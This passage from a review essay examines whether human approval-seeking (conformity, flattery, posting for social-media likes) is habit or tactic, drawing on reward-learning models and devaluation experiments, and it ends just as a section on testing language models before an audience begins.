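Players conformed to the group. In the first study, they were slightly more likely to choose a losing shape again if everyone had picked it than if both of the others had rejected it. The imitation rule fitted players' choices best in both studies, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Adding a social reward to it didn't help. By the same measure, imitation alone fitted better than the rule with both for 89 of 119 players in the first study and 190 of 240 in the second.

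The colour results were also evidence against the reward account. In the first study, players' ratings of the colours changed according to whether the colours had appeared with wins or losses, but not according to whether players had agreed. When players chose between two colours, they showed no significant preference in either study for the one that had appeared with agreement.

In the second study, players preferred colours that had accompanied wins to colours that had accompanied losses, but only when both other players had chosen differently. Mauter and Liljeholm suggest that players enjoyed being right, but enjoyed it less when everyone else was right too. Half of the players were earning money for charity, and their colour ratings didn't consistently follow money or agreement. Since these ratings didn't show the effect of money, they are weak evidence about whether agreement mattered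 to this group.

A small social reward could have gone undetected. With $\gamma$ at 0.08, full agreement would be worth 16 cents, while the shapes paid about $2 or $4.50 on average, and even money had only a modest effect on the colours. But such a small reward couldn't explain much conformity. In the worked example, each agreeing player would have to be worth $2.60 for the social-reward rule to raise the score as much as imitation does, and a reward that large should have had a detectable effect on the colours.

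### Copying as a third possibility

If Mauter and Liljeholm are right, some behaviour that looks like approval-seeking is neither a rewarded habit nor a tactic. Copying resembles a repetition habit in that neither depends on how well an action turns out, but copying strengthens actions a person has seen others do rather than actions they have done themselves. Mauter and Liljeholm suggest that copying may also help inflexible habits form.

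Suppose an employee praises the manager's weak plan because everyone else at the table has just praised it. If the employee learned that a distant committee now decides promotions, they would keep praising the manager for as long as their colleagues did, and so would fail the usual test for a tactic. If the colleagues stopped, the employee would gradually stop too, even if praise still earned promotions. Researchers could therefore mistake copying for habit unless they change what other people do as well as the reward.

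The gambling task cannot show how much people conform to be liked, because it gave them almost no chance to be liked. The players were strangers who knew one another only by invented names, and they couldn't praise, mock or exclude anyone. They also chose before seeing what the others had picked, whereas Asch's students heard the group's answers first and had to contradict them aloud to give the right one. Mauter and Liljeholm accept that reward may matter more where conforming prevents ostracism or harassment.

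They reply that most of the studies behind the reward account also took place on a screen and so have the same limitation. They also cite a 2021 study by Levorsen and colleagues that found no common brain signal for social and ordinary rewards. Neither point settles what happens face to face. To test that, researchers could repeat the colour test with the players in one room, where they would have to announce their choices aloud and could see one another's reactions.

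## Posting on social media for likes

The players in the gambling task could agree with one another but had no way to show approval. Users of Instagram, Facebook or Twitter (now X) can like a post with one tap, and the platform counts the likes. Researchers can therefore study posting much as they study a rat pressing a lever. Each post is an act, its likes are the reward, and the time until the next post suggests how keen the person is to post again.

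The older laboratory experiments used an experimenter's nod or murmur as the sign of approval, and usually lasted a single session. Social media records cover thousands of people posting for their own reasons over months or years. Each post has a time stamp, so researchers can check whether someone posted again sooner after a post that got many likes. Likes are an imperfect measure of approval, because friends may give them out of politeness. People also post to sell things, share news or keep a diary, and may not care much about likes.

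### Likes and the gap between posts

An animal that can press a lever whenever it wants tends to press faster when rewards come at a higher rate. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, looked for the same pattern in more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

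Their model balances two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, because the person has to find something new to photograph, while waiting means going without likes. If $\tau$ is the gap before a post, $R$ the likes it earns, $C$ the person's sensitivity to effort and $\bar R$ the average rate of reward they are used to, the net reward is

$$R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar R\,\tau.$$

The sum of the two costs is lowest when the gap is $\sqrt{C/\bar R}$. As an invented example, suppose $C$ is 8 and the usual reward, $\bar R$, is 2 a day. The sum is 8 + 2 = 10 for a gap of one day, 4 + 4 = 8 for two days, and 2 + 8 = 10 for four days, so two days is best. If the usual reward rises to 8 a day, the best gap falls to one day.

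People in this model find the best gap between posts by trial and error. If someone waits longer than last time and the net reward is disappointing, they tend to wait less the next time. A rise in the average reward also shortens the gaps. The model is therefore related to cached-value control.

The model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which each person posted at a constant average rate. On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the three forums, they were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. These comparisons split each person's history into two halves, which makes the effect look large. When the reward rate rose by 1%, the average gap on Instagram shrank by only about five minutes.

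Likes and posting can also rise together for other reasons. A gardener has more to photograph in June, and other gardeners are probably more interested then too. Lindström and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that past likes helped predict the next gap between posts even after accounting for earlier gaps. They also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received likes that supposedly came from other participants, with 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Gaps were about 11% longer in the half with fewer likes.

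The experiment is good evidence that likes can speed up posting, at least for half an hour among strangers. It doesn't show how, because at least two explanations predict shorter gaps between posts. Someone whose memes are doing well might post more because the last few posts were rewarded with likes, or might conclude that this audience shares their sense of humour and decide to give it more.

Lindström and colleagues also sorted users by how they seemed to learn and found four groups, one of which hardly responded to likes. Of the two models, the constant-rate model described that group much better.

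### Posters who don't speed up

Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, suspected that people stop responding to likes once posting becomes a habit. Familiar cues such as the sofa, a moment of boredom or the app's icon would then be enough to trigger a post.

Anderson and Wood first re-analysed the Instagram data. They removed accounts that averaged more than 1,000 likes per post, since these might belong to professional teams or have bought their likes, and kept 1,836 users. Likes shortened the gap before the next post mainly for people who posted infrequently. Anderson and Wood acknowledge two weaknesses in this result. They used frequent posting as their measure of habit, and frequent posters have short gaps by definition. The data also gave each post's total likes but not when they arrived, so some likes may have come after the next post,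 too late to have encouraged it.

The second study followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. to record reactions as they came in. The participants made 1,907 posts. They also rated how much they posted "automatically" or "without thinking", and reported how often they had posted over the previous month.

People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a post that had attracted more positive reactions, but people with strong habits did not. The pattern was similar but less clear when the researchers measured habit by past posting frequency instead of the questionnaire. People who posted twice a week posted again only slightly sooner after more reactions, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

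The third study examined a Facebook redesign of 20 April 2007, which made friends' posts more prominent and added a prompt for users to write what they were doing. Anderson and Wood compared the posting of 5,319 users in the month before and the month after. According to their model, the gap between posts shrank by about 10% for someone who had been posting once a week and grew by about 43% for someone who had been posting daily. The researchers think the new layout removed cues that had triggered the frequent posters' habit. Those users returned to their earlier pace over the following months, which is consistent with their getting used to the new page.

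Few users can have posted daily, so the 43% change for daily posters comes from extending a straight line far beyond most of the data. Users had averaged about 15 posts in the previous six months, with a standard deviation of about 20. A daily poster, with 180, was more than eight standard deviations above the average. Even the "infrequent" weekly poster, with 26, posted more than average. The study also had no comparison group that kept the old design, although the researchers found no similar change around a date one month later.

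All these differences between habitual and occasional posters were very small. Cohen's $f^2$ is the variation an effect explains divided by the variation the whole model leaves unexplained, and researchers usually call 0.02 a small effect.

| Study | Users | Measure of habit | $f^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram re-analysis | 1,836 | Posting frequency | 0.005 |
| Facebook, one week | 121 | Questionnaire | 0.018 |
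| Facebook, one week | 121 | Past posting frequency | 0.016 |
| Facebook redesign | 5,319 | Past posting frequency | 0.0003 |

For the redesign, the difference explains 3 parts of the variation for every 10,000 it leaves unexplained. The time until someone's next post also depends on work, sleep, holidays and whether anything worth posting has happened, so a real effect might look small in these data. But nobody could use these results to predict how a particular person will react to a popular post.

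### Caring about reactions without responding to them

Habitual posters seemed to care about likes at least as much as other users did, so indifference probably doesn't explain why they ignored them. When Anderson and Wood asked the Facebook users how much feedback mattered to them, those with stronger habits said it mattered slightly more. When the researchers measured habit by past frequency, they found no difference. Habitual posters were also at least as likely as others to say that they posted more often after positive feedback, but their records didn't show this.

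What they said they wanted evidently didn't control their posting, much as explicit instructions didn't protect people in the study of automatic value learning. On average, though, the Facebook users rated the importance of feedback at only 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9, a little below the midpoint.

Posting faster is also only one way to seek approval. When Anderson and Wood controlled for habit and the number of reactions in the Facebook study, they unexpectedly found that people who said feedback mattered more to them waited longer between posts. People who care a lot about reactions may take longer to choose a photograph and rewrite the caption, and may prefer posting nothing to posting something dull. If so, they are seeking approval more carefully than someone who posts again whenever a picture does well, but a measure based on speed would miss this.

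Some frequent posters may also have a plan that makes the likes on any one post unimportant. A baker who posts a loaf every morning may believe that regular posting will build a following over the next year, so getting only two likes on Tuesday is no reason to skip Wednesday. In the records, this baker would look the same as someone who posts from habit until the baker realized that no following was coming and stopped.

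Alternatively, frequent posters might have less to learn from each post, because someone who has shared 500 photographs already knows roughly how many likes to expect. For a dissertation, *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* (2024), Anderson followed 400 Twitter users for two weeks and compared each post's reward with that person's usual reward. Less frequent posters changed their pace when a post did unusually well, but highly frequent posters did not. Frequent posters therefore seem to disregard even surprising success, although the baker would also disregard it.

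### Two controllers and a weight

Sorting people into habitual and occasional posters leaves out the possibility that habit and reward learning both affect the same post. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, built a model that estimates how much each process contributes to each person's posting. They fitted it to data from 2,696 Twitter users, using 1,138 to develop the analysis and 1,558 to test it.

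One part of the model, the habit controller, keeps a running estimate $H$ of the person's usual gap and suggests repeating it. After each post, it moves the estimate towards the gap that has just occurred:

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha_A(\tau - H).$$

Likes don't appear in this rule. It's a repetition habit in the sense used earlier, except that what the person repeats is a pace.

The reward-learning controller keeps a running estimate $\hat R$ of how many likes a post will get, and updates it in the same way as a cached value. It suggests a gap of $C/\hat R$ days between posts, where $C$ again reflects the effort of posting quickly. If $C$ is 20, it suggests one day when the person expects 20 likes and four days when the person expects 5.

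The model combines the two suggestions using a habit weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{gap} = \omega H + (1-\omega)\frac{C}{\hat R}.$$

The result is an average, and actual gaps vary randomly around it.

Suppose two people are used to posting every 2 days. Their likes then fall from 20 per post to 5. The reward-learning controller has had time to adjust, so its suggested interval between posts has risen from 1 day to 4, but their habits haven't changed yet.

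| Habit weight | Gap before likes collapse | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 days | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 days |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 days | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 days |

The same loss of approval adds 0.6 days to one person's gap between posts and 2.4 days to the other's. Both people have the same two controllers and differ only in how those controllers are weighted, though an observer might say that the first posts out of habit and the second posts to get likes.

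A large habit weight slows the adjustment but doesn't prevent it, because longer gaps gradually become the new habit. If each post moves $H$ a tenth of the way towards the latest gap, the person with a weight of 0.8 takes about 34 posts, or around three months, to move from a habit of 2 days to one of 3. The person with a weight of 0.2 takes about 8 posts, or a month. Both eventually settle at 4 days. A researcher who watched the first person for only a week, as in the Facebook study, could easily conclude that likes had no effect on that person.

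### How well the mixture fits

Turner and colleagues compared seven models. Two had neither controller, and their posting pace was either constant or gradually changing. One had only the habit controller, two had only reward learning, and two combined habit and reward learning. In each of the last two pairs, one model learned equally fast from good and bad surprises, and the other could learn from them at different speeds. A combined model fitted best in both samples, and both combined models fitted the test sample better than Lindström and colleagues' model did. The result held when the researchers counted retweets as rewards instead of likes.

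The best of the seven models could still fit poorly, so the researchers also looked for a direct sign of reward learning. A reward learner should tend to post again sooner after a post that gets more likes than the previous few. The researchers simulated posting histories from each model, and only the models with reward learning produced this pattern. Real users showed it too, with a standardised effect of −0.031. Squaring that gives about 0.001, so unexpected likes account for roughly 0.1% of the variation in how the time between a user's posts changes from one post to the next.

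The effect was even weaker (−0.011) in the artificial users with both controllers and stronger (−0.050 or −0.041) in those who learned only from rewards. Real people fell in between. Turner and colleagues conclude that their model probably understates how much people learn from likes.

More frequent posters had higher habit weights, consistent with Anderson and Wood's findings. This relationship was also weak (0.108), accounting for about 1% of the variation between people. Frequent posters were not detectably slower to learn from likes overall. In the model's terms, they seem to register the reward about as well as others but give it less influence over when they post.

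A high habit weight shows that a person's pace of posting is persistent, and habit is one possible reason. The habit controller predicts that someone's next gap between posts will be like their recent ones, which would also be true of a person with a demanding month at work or a new baby, even without a habit of posting. The gradually changing model was meant to capture such drifts, but it allows only one smooth change over the whole period, so it can't capture a quiet March followed by a busy April.

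The effect of likes may not be general either. *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (Mirea, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 7,736 Twitter users, in three groups, posted more the day after they received more likes than usual. The largest group did, with a standardised effect of 0.030. The effect was 0.006 in the second group, which wasn't statistically significant, and −0.017 in the third, where people posted slightly less. Mirea and colleagues averaged over whole days, whereas Turner and colleagues compared each post with the ones just before it, which may explain some of the difference in results. A popular post may also leave some people satisfied for a while.

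### Why responding to likes is not yet a tactic

One of the model's controllers repeats the recent pace of posting, and the other adjusts it according to how well past posts did. Neither plans, so both are forms of habitual approval-seeking by the definitions used here. The habit weight is therefore not a scale from habit to tactic, and responding to likes in this model is not tactical. Turner and colleagues use the terms differently. They follow a theory in which this kind of reward learning counts as "goal-directed" because it is sensitive to reward, and they state that their model leaves planning out.

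The best evidence of a tactic would be how a user behaves just after hearing some news, as with the employee who hears that a committee now decides promotions. For example, Twitter might tell a user that all of last month's likes came from automated accounts, which it has now blocked. Ordinary records rarely include news like this, and planners and reward learners can both post less after likes decline.

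Timing is also a limited measure of tactics, because people who want approval can choose what to post and who will see it, while the model treats every post as the same act. A user might share a political joke with close friends and a holiday photograph with colleagues. The model also assumes that the number of likes doesn't depend on how often someone posts, but followers may tire of a person who posts five times a day. A user who realised this might respond to falling likes by waiting longer so that people would welcome the next post, and the model would count this tactic as reward learning.

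### Working for a duller TikTok

None of these studies made approval itself less valuable, as a devaluation test requires. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on social media in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, but the reward was time spent watching TikTok videos.

Of the 235 participants, 122 agreed that they felt addicted to TikTok and 113 disagreed. They chose whether to accept offers of points for clicking a mouse rapidly, and they believed the points would earn them more time on TikTok. The hardest offers required 90% of their top clicking speed for 17 seconds. In one half of the session TikTok was normal, and in the other it was in black and white with no sound. Participants scrolled through that half's version for a minute and a half before each round of offers, so they knew what they were working for.

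They liked the dull version much less (by 0.969 standard deviations), but their general willingness to accept the offers hardly changed (an effect of −0.005). The data were more than six times as likely if the dull version had no effect on willingness as if it had one.

Participants had only just learned to click for TikTok points, so a long-established habit could hardly explain this result, even though it looks like a failed devaluation test. Anyone who refused an offer had to wait as long as the clicking would have taken, so bored participants may have preferred to click. Some may have wanted to do well at the task or to please the researchers. The researchers also measured general willingness separately from sensitivity to the number of points on offer, and a duller reward could have affected that sensitivity without affecting general willingness.

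If people who feel addicted to TikTok use it compulsively, they should be less sensitive than others to a drop in its value. Gunschera and colleagues found no sign of this, and the slight difference between the groups was in the opposite direction. The people who felt addicted enjoyed normal TikTok more and lost more of that enjoyment when the colour and sound were removed. Feeling unable to stop is therefore weak evidence that someone is acting out of habit, which is also a reason for caution about questionnaires that ask people how automatically they post.

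The experiment provides little evidence about approval-seeking, because participants watched other people's videos alone and had nobody to impress. Someone who finds silent black-and-white videos tedious may still check every few minutes whether anyone has liked their own videos.

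## What the human cases say about habit and tactic

None of the experiments on approval-seeking in people included a full devaluation test, which would make someone's good opinion worthless to people who had learned to seek it. Researchers instead ran weaker tests of whether the behaviour changes with the target's power, who can see it, how much attention people can spare and what they gain from it, and of whether people know they are doing it.

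| Case | Target's power | Publicity | Attention | Reward | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Yes: men did more to please a supervisor who had discretion | No good test | No good test | Yes: women matched a man's views only if he was attractive | Doubtful: flatterers may believe their own praise |
| Need for approval | No good test | Yes: people give more flattering answers in public | No good test | Unclear: high scorers responded more to approval in only some experiments | Unclear: people may hide what they noticed |
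| Self-monitoring | Yes, in high self-monitors, who copied a powerful partner more | Yes: people boast less if the audience will learn the truth | Partly: an unaccustomed manner impairs memory of the conversation | No good test | Often not: people copy gestures without noticing |
| Conformity | No good test | Yes: private answers cut mistakes by about two thirds | No good test | Yes for outside rewards, but agreement itself had no clear value | Partly: people underestimate how often they gave in |
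| Posting for likes | No good test | No good test | No good test | Slightly, and mainly in occasional posters | Partly: frequent posters misjudge how likes affect them |

Ten of the 25 cells have no good test, and four of those are in the attention column. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) used a method that could fill them. They tired people by having them answer the phone and do other everyday things with their non-dominant hand. On those days people kept their habits, good and bad, but did fewer of the things they did only occasionally. If flattery is a habit, a tired employee should flatter the manager at least as much as a rested one.

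In the power and publicity columns, approval-seeking changed with the audience wherever researchers tested this well. That seems to favour tactics, but Neal and colleagues point out that other people can cue habits, just as places can, so an employee may have one habit for managers and another for colleagues. Such a change is better evidence of a tactic when the situation is too unusual for anyone to have a habit for it, as when an interviewer wrongly believed that a coin toss would decide who got a job.

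People also tend to explain their own behaviour by goals rather than habits. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a study in which coffee drinkers reported their tiredness, surroundings and coffee drinking eight times a day for a week. Habit and tiredness had similar effects on when they drank coffee, but the drinkers thought tiredness mattered much more. Flattery may be an exception, because flatterers have a reason not to notice that they want something.

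The claim that the line between habit and tactic is blurred could mean four things. People may mix habitual and tactical acts. They may choose a tactic and then carry it out automatically. A tactic may become a habit with practice. Or the features that supposedly define each kind may not occur together.

### People who do both

The clearest evidence of mixing in a social setting comes from Hackel and colleagues, who had 65 people hire financial advisors in an online game. Each round showed one of two pairs of cartoon advisors. In each pair, one advisor always invested in a stock called Axiom and the other in one called Zephyr. The stocks paid between 0 and 9 points, and their payouts drifted over 150 rounds.

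Suppose a player hires the Axiom advisor from the first pair and earns 9 points, and the next round shows the second pair. A planner would hire the second pair's Axiom advisor because the stock is doing well. A cached-value learner would have no new reason to, because it has learned nothing about that advisor. Players did apply what they had learned to the other pair, but they were especially likely to return to a high-scoring stock when they could do so through the same advisor.

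The researchers' model gives each advisor a weighted average of two values,

$$wP + (1-w)C,$$

where $P$ is the value a planner would work out and $C$ is the cached value. The average $w$ was 0.83, so players mostly planned. As an invented example, suppose an old favourite has usually paid 8 points but holds a stock now worth 2, while a rival has usually paid 3 and holds a stock worth 4. At a $w$ of 0.83 the favourite scores 3.0 and the rival 3.8, so the player switches. At 0.5 the scores are 5.0 and 3.5, and the player stays with the favourite.

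Both values also affected whom players liked, though the evidence for cached value was weaker. On a seven-point scale, liking rose by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of planned value and by 0.16 for each standard deviation of cached value. The cached-value effect narrowly missed statistical significance. It was 0.31 among players who relied more on cached value (a $w$ of 0.70) and practically zero among pure planners.

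Hackel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people played a money-sharing game with partners who differed in how much they gave and how generous they were. They then chose a partner for a puzzle, where generosity was useful but past payments were not. Past payments still affected their choices, which is closer to a habit because the preference persisted when it was no longer useful.

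These players were choosing whom to deal with, and nothing they did could make the cartoon advisors like them. Among the five cases, posting for likes has the most explicit evidence of mixed processes, because the model that best fitted Twitter users combined a repeated pace of posting with a response to likes. Neither process is planning, so the model doesn't provide evidence about tactics.

### Automatic tactics and habitual goals

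The people who wanted to get along with someone and copied her gestures without noticing are a good example of a tactic that runs automatically. So are the company directors who worked up a liking for a colleague before a meeting, if they did it on purpose. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of Balleine and Dezfouli's theory, describes routines like the tea drinker's as chunks. People choose a whole chunk for what it achieves and don't check the result of each step.

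A devaluation test could therefore give different results for the chunk and for a step inside it. Suppose an employee's routine for pleasing managers is to smile, praise the slides and ask an easy question. If a manager turns out to dislike praise for slides, the employee may praise the slides anyway, because that step comes after the smile. The same employee may drop the whole routine after learning that the manager no longer decides promotions.

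A person can also do the opposite, choosing a goal by habit and then planning how to reach it. Kool and colleagues give the example of an experienced journalist who sets out to get interviews every day because they have always been worth getting. Getting one with a president takes a different plan from getting one with a dissident.

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) tested this idea with a variant of the spaceship game. Players chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the other two usually led to a red one. Each action had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

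Suppose a player picks action 1, hoping to reach blue, but lands on green and finds a reward. A planner would ignore this, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A player who cached values for actions would become more likely to choose action 1 but not action 3. Kool and colleagues report that in several experiments, players also became more likely to choose action 3. They seem to have credited the reward to their goal of reaching blue.

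A later experiment gave this idea only partial support. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, had 86 people judge moving shapes by colour, shape or direction, with a symbol showing which rule to use each time. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants did the task again without rewards. The researchers had told them at the start of the session that the rewards would stop.

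People were still slightly better at the rule that had been well rewarded. They answered 1.7% faster, and their odds of being right were 15% higher, which would raise an accuracy of 74% to about 77%. If that rule had become a rigid habit, they should also have been worse at switching to the other rules, but they were not reliably worse. They also had to use whichever rule the symbol indicated, so the experiment tested how well they pursued a goal more than how they picked one.

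Self-monitoring best fits the idea of a habitual goal. Someone might set out to please whoever is in the room because that has usually been worthwhile, and then work out carefully how to please this person. They would pass most tests for a tactic, because their behaviour would suit each new audience. The habit would show only if researchers removed every reason to please anyone and the person still tried to. The goal might also be to avoid disapproval, and *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people persist with goals of that sort.

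### Hardening with practice

Calculated flattery seems to become a habit after enough years. In *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, Wood and Neal (2007) give the standard account of how this happens. Someone pursuing a goal repeats an act in the same setting, and the setting gradually comes to trigger the act without the goal. A change of goal then does little to weaken the association.

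Wood and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment with food that supports this. Hungry people learned to choose carrots whenever an abstract image appeared, and the researchers then offered them carrots or M&Ms. People with a lot of training were more likely to keep choosing carrots when the image was on the screen than when it was not, while those with little training tended to choose M&Ms either way. The image had no obvious connection to anyone's reasons for eating carrots, so it probably worked as a cue.

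None of the five cases shows approval-seeking hardening from a tactic into a habit. Frequent posters respond less to likes than occasional ones, which is what we would expect if posting becomes a habit, but the two groups may have differed from the start. In the longer version of Asch's experiment, students hardly changed even though the group gave 36 wrong answers instead of the usual 12, but a single experiment is far too short to rule out hardening. Researchers would need to follow new employees from their first calculated compliments and check every few months whether they keep giving them after learning that the compliments no longer help.

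Practice can also make a plan easier without turning it into a habit. A distracting task normally suppresses planning in the spaceship game, but Kool and colleagues cite a study by Economides and colleagues in which, after training, people planned despite the distraction. Someone who has learned to flatter a manager without effort might therefore still be planning the compliments, and might stop on hearing that the manager is leaving.

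### Planning in a gut reaction

Psychologists have usually paired planning with deliberate judgement, and cached values with automatic reactions. In *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, Hommel (2019) rejects the contrast between will and habit altogether and points out that nobody has a comprehensive system for telling willed actions from habitual ones. But an experiment published the same year seemed to confirm the usual pairing.

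Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019), in *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, had people choose between two invented social groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. Choosing one group led to a horizontal bar, and choosing the other led to a vertical bar. One bar was followed by a gain of five points and the other by a loss. They then swapped the effects of the bars without showing the groups again. Someone who planned ahead could work out that choosing the group that had lost them points would now gain them points.

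People's stated opinions of the groups reflected this change, but their automatic reactions did not. The researchers measured those reactions with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as fast as they can. Someone who prefers Laapians tends to be faster when Laapian names share a key with pleasant words. Across three studies with 2,354 people, automatic reactions seemed to depend on past rewards and not on the new information.

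Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, repeated the experiment with 751 people and again found no change in automatic reactions. Participants also said that the group that had first brought them points was morally better, and swapping the bars did not change this opinion. Anyone who believes a group is good has reason to keep preferring it, however many points a bar now brings. The unchanged reactions could therefore have come from planning.

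In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds to prevent moral judgements. 989 people tried to make a piglet grow by choosing which of the two to burn in a machine. One fuel produced food and the other produced water. One of these products made the piglet grow, and the other made it shrink. Some people then learned that food and water had swapped effects, while others learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. None of them used the fuels again before the test.

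The automatic preference for the fuel that had been useful fell from 0.38 to about 0.21 on the test's scale in both groups. A further analysis of people's errors attributed the drop to automatic rather than controlled processes. In a third experiment, 832 people glimpsed a picture of one of the fuels and then judged whether an abstract painting was pleasant. Without news, the useful fuel raised the share of "pleasant" answers by 21 percentage points more than the other fuel did. After either kind of news, the difference was 3 points.

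So a quick, spontaneous reaction can reflect a consequence that the person has worked out but never experienced. An employee's warmth towards a manager could cool as soon as the news about the committee arrives, without any deliberate decision. But the experiments measured feelings about fuel, and flattery is an action directed at a person. The first experiment also suggests that an employee who stays warm could be misread as acting from habit, when they may have reasonably concluded from years of fair treatment that the manager is a good person.

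In several of the human cases, the usual features of habit did not all occur together. High self-monitors copied the gestures of a powerful partner more than those of other people, although copying takes little effort and usually goes unnoticed. Frequent posters said that likes mattered to them but did not change how often they posted in response to them. Lack of effort, lack of awareness and insensitivity to reward are therefore poor evidence for one another and need to be measured separately.

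### Whether habits need goals

Some psychologists doubt that any action is free of goals. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habits respond to changes in the value of a goal and the chance of reaching it. The response may be slow because people pay little attention to the results of routine acts. They think a habit that continues long after it has stopped serving its original goal has probably become attached to another one.

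Wood, Mazar and Neal hold that familiar surroundings trigger a habit directly, even if the person first formed it in pursuit of a goal. They give this explanation for why a professor walked up to an entrance he knew was closed for renovation: the familiar walk across campus triggered his usual route. On a rival account, a leftover goal of using the old door overrode his new goal.

Their main objection is that nobody could refute the rival account, because a defender can always suggest another goal that an experiment hasn't ruled out. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* raises a similar problem about a task in which people name the colour of a printed word and find it hard not to read the word. Kruglanski and Szumowska attribute this to an entrenched goal of reading, but it is unclear what this explanation predicts that an explanation based on ordinary habit would not.

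In one of the best-known experiments in the dispute, Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or stale popcorn in 2011. People who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate the stale popcorn even though they said they disliked it, while others ate less of it. When the researchers moved the experiment to a meeting room and showed music videos, both groups ate more fresh popcorn than stale.

De Houwer suggested that regular visitors may value eating popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues reply that those visitors should then have said they liked the popcorn more, but people can value a ritual without enjoying the food. The meeting room result doesn't rule out De Houwer's explanation either, because the goal of having a proper evening at the cinema would be missing there too. The carrot experiment is stronger evidence for cues because an abstract image is much harder to connect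 with a goal.

The two sides also disagree about three experiments that De Houwer and colleagues published in 2018. People learned which key earned points for each picture of a fruit, and then heard that different keys would earn points. They switched easily, which the researchers took as evidence that goals control habits. Wood and her co-authors reanalysed the response times and found that people were slower on the items designed to produce habits, by about a fifth of a second at first according to the fitted model, and that the gap closed over 36 trials. People may have been slower because they were holding back the old response, but those items could also have been more confusing.

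De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied that Wood's team had used the word "habit" ambiguously. The complaint has some merit, since the word covers both repetition habits and cached values, and cached values do depend on reward.

The dispute is especially hard to settle for approval-seeking because another goal could nearly always explain the behavior. An employee who keeps praising a manager with no say over promotions might want to be polite, avoid an awkward silence or feel like a kind person. Researchers could ask for the employee's opinion by email, which removes cues such as the slides and the manager's expectant look. If praise drops although the employee still wants to please, cues are the likelier explanation. Anyone who favors a goal-based explanation would have to say before the test which goal the email removes.

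### Two mechanisms and one compliment

A defender of the dichotomy can accept most of this evidence. Two separate mechanisms would produce mixed behaviour if both were active, just as a bilingual speaker can use two languages in one sentence without making them one language. Automatic tactics and tactics that have hardened into habits are also compatible with the dichotomy, because one mechanism could start an act that the other finishes, or gradually take over from the other.

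Brain damage provides good evidence for separate mechanisms. Wood and colleagues report that damage to the striatum, as in Parkinson's disease, impairs habit learning but leaves people able to learn the same tasks flexibly. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions, which causes amnesia, has roughly the opposite effect. A single mechanism could not easily produce both patterns. Wood and colleagues count posting for likes as similar evidence because likes affected occasional posters and a redesign disrupted frequent ones, but those differences were tiny.

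The defence works for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that each compliment comes from only one of them. Kool and colleagues describe a proposal by Keramati and colleagues that people plan a step or two ahead and then use a cached value for later steps. In a three-step game, players seemed to plan for the second step and rely on cached values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on cached values for both.

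An employee could do this when complimenting a manager. The employee predicts that praise will please the manager, and "a pleased manager" has a high stored value because pleasing managers led to promotions for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of pleasing the manager is 0.8 and the stored value is 10, so the compliment is worth 8. If the employee learns that this manager hates flattery, they lower the chance to 0.1, the compliment's value drops to 1, and they stop praising, which makes the praise tactical with respect to the manager's taste. If they learn instead that a committee now decides promotions, they change neither number and keep praising, so the praise is habitual with respect to the benefit.

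Whether a behaviour is habit or tactic can also depend on timing. In an architecture called Dyna, planning simulates sequences of events in the background and updates the cached values as if those events had happened. Gershman, Markman and Otto tested this in 2014. People learned that action A was better than action B, and then learned separately that the place A led to was worse than the place B led to. When they chose again, they shifted towards B, although they had never experienced the whole sequence.

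A distracting task reduced the shift if people did it while learning about the two places, but not if they did it while making the final choice. A short rest before that choice increased the shift. People seem to have already updated their cached values before choosing, and so did not need to plan during the choice. Melnikoff and Kurdi note that the same process could explain their own results, though nobody has tested this.

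If approval-seeking works this way, an employee who hears about the committee on Friday afternoon might still praise the manager's slides an hour later. By Monday, after thinking it over, they might feel no urge to praise the next set. A researcher would therefore call the praise a habit if they tested the employee on Friday, but a tactic if they waited until Monday.

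## Language models answering before an audience

Researchers can test whether an audience affects a language model far more easily than they can with people, because the model's audience is usually a sentence in the prompt. They can tell a model that its vote is secret or that its colleagues will see it, and run each version hundreds of times. However, such a sentence may not affect a model the way a room full of people affects a person.

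### Personality tests

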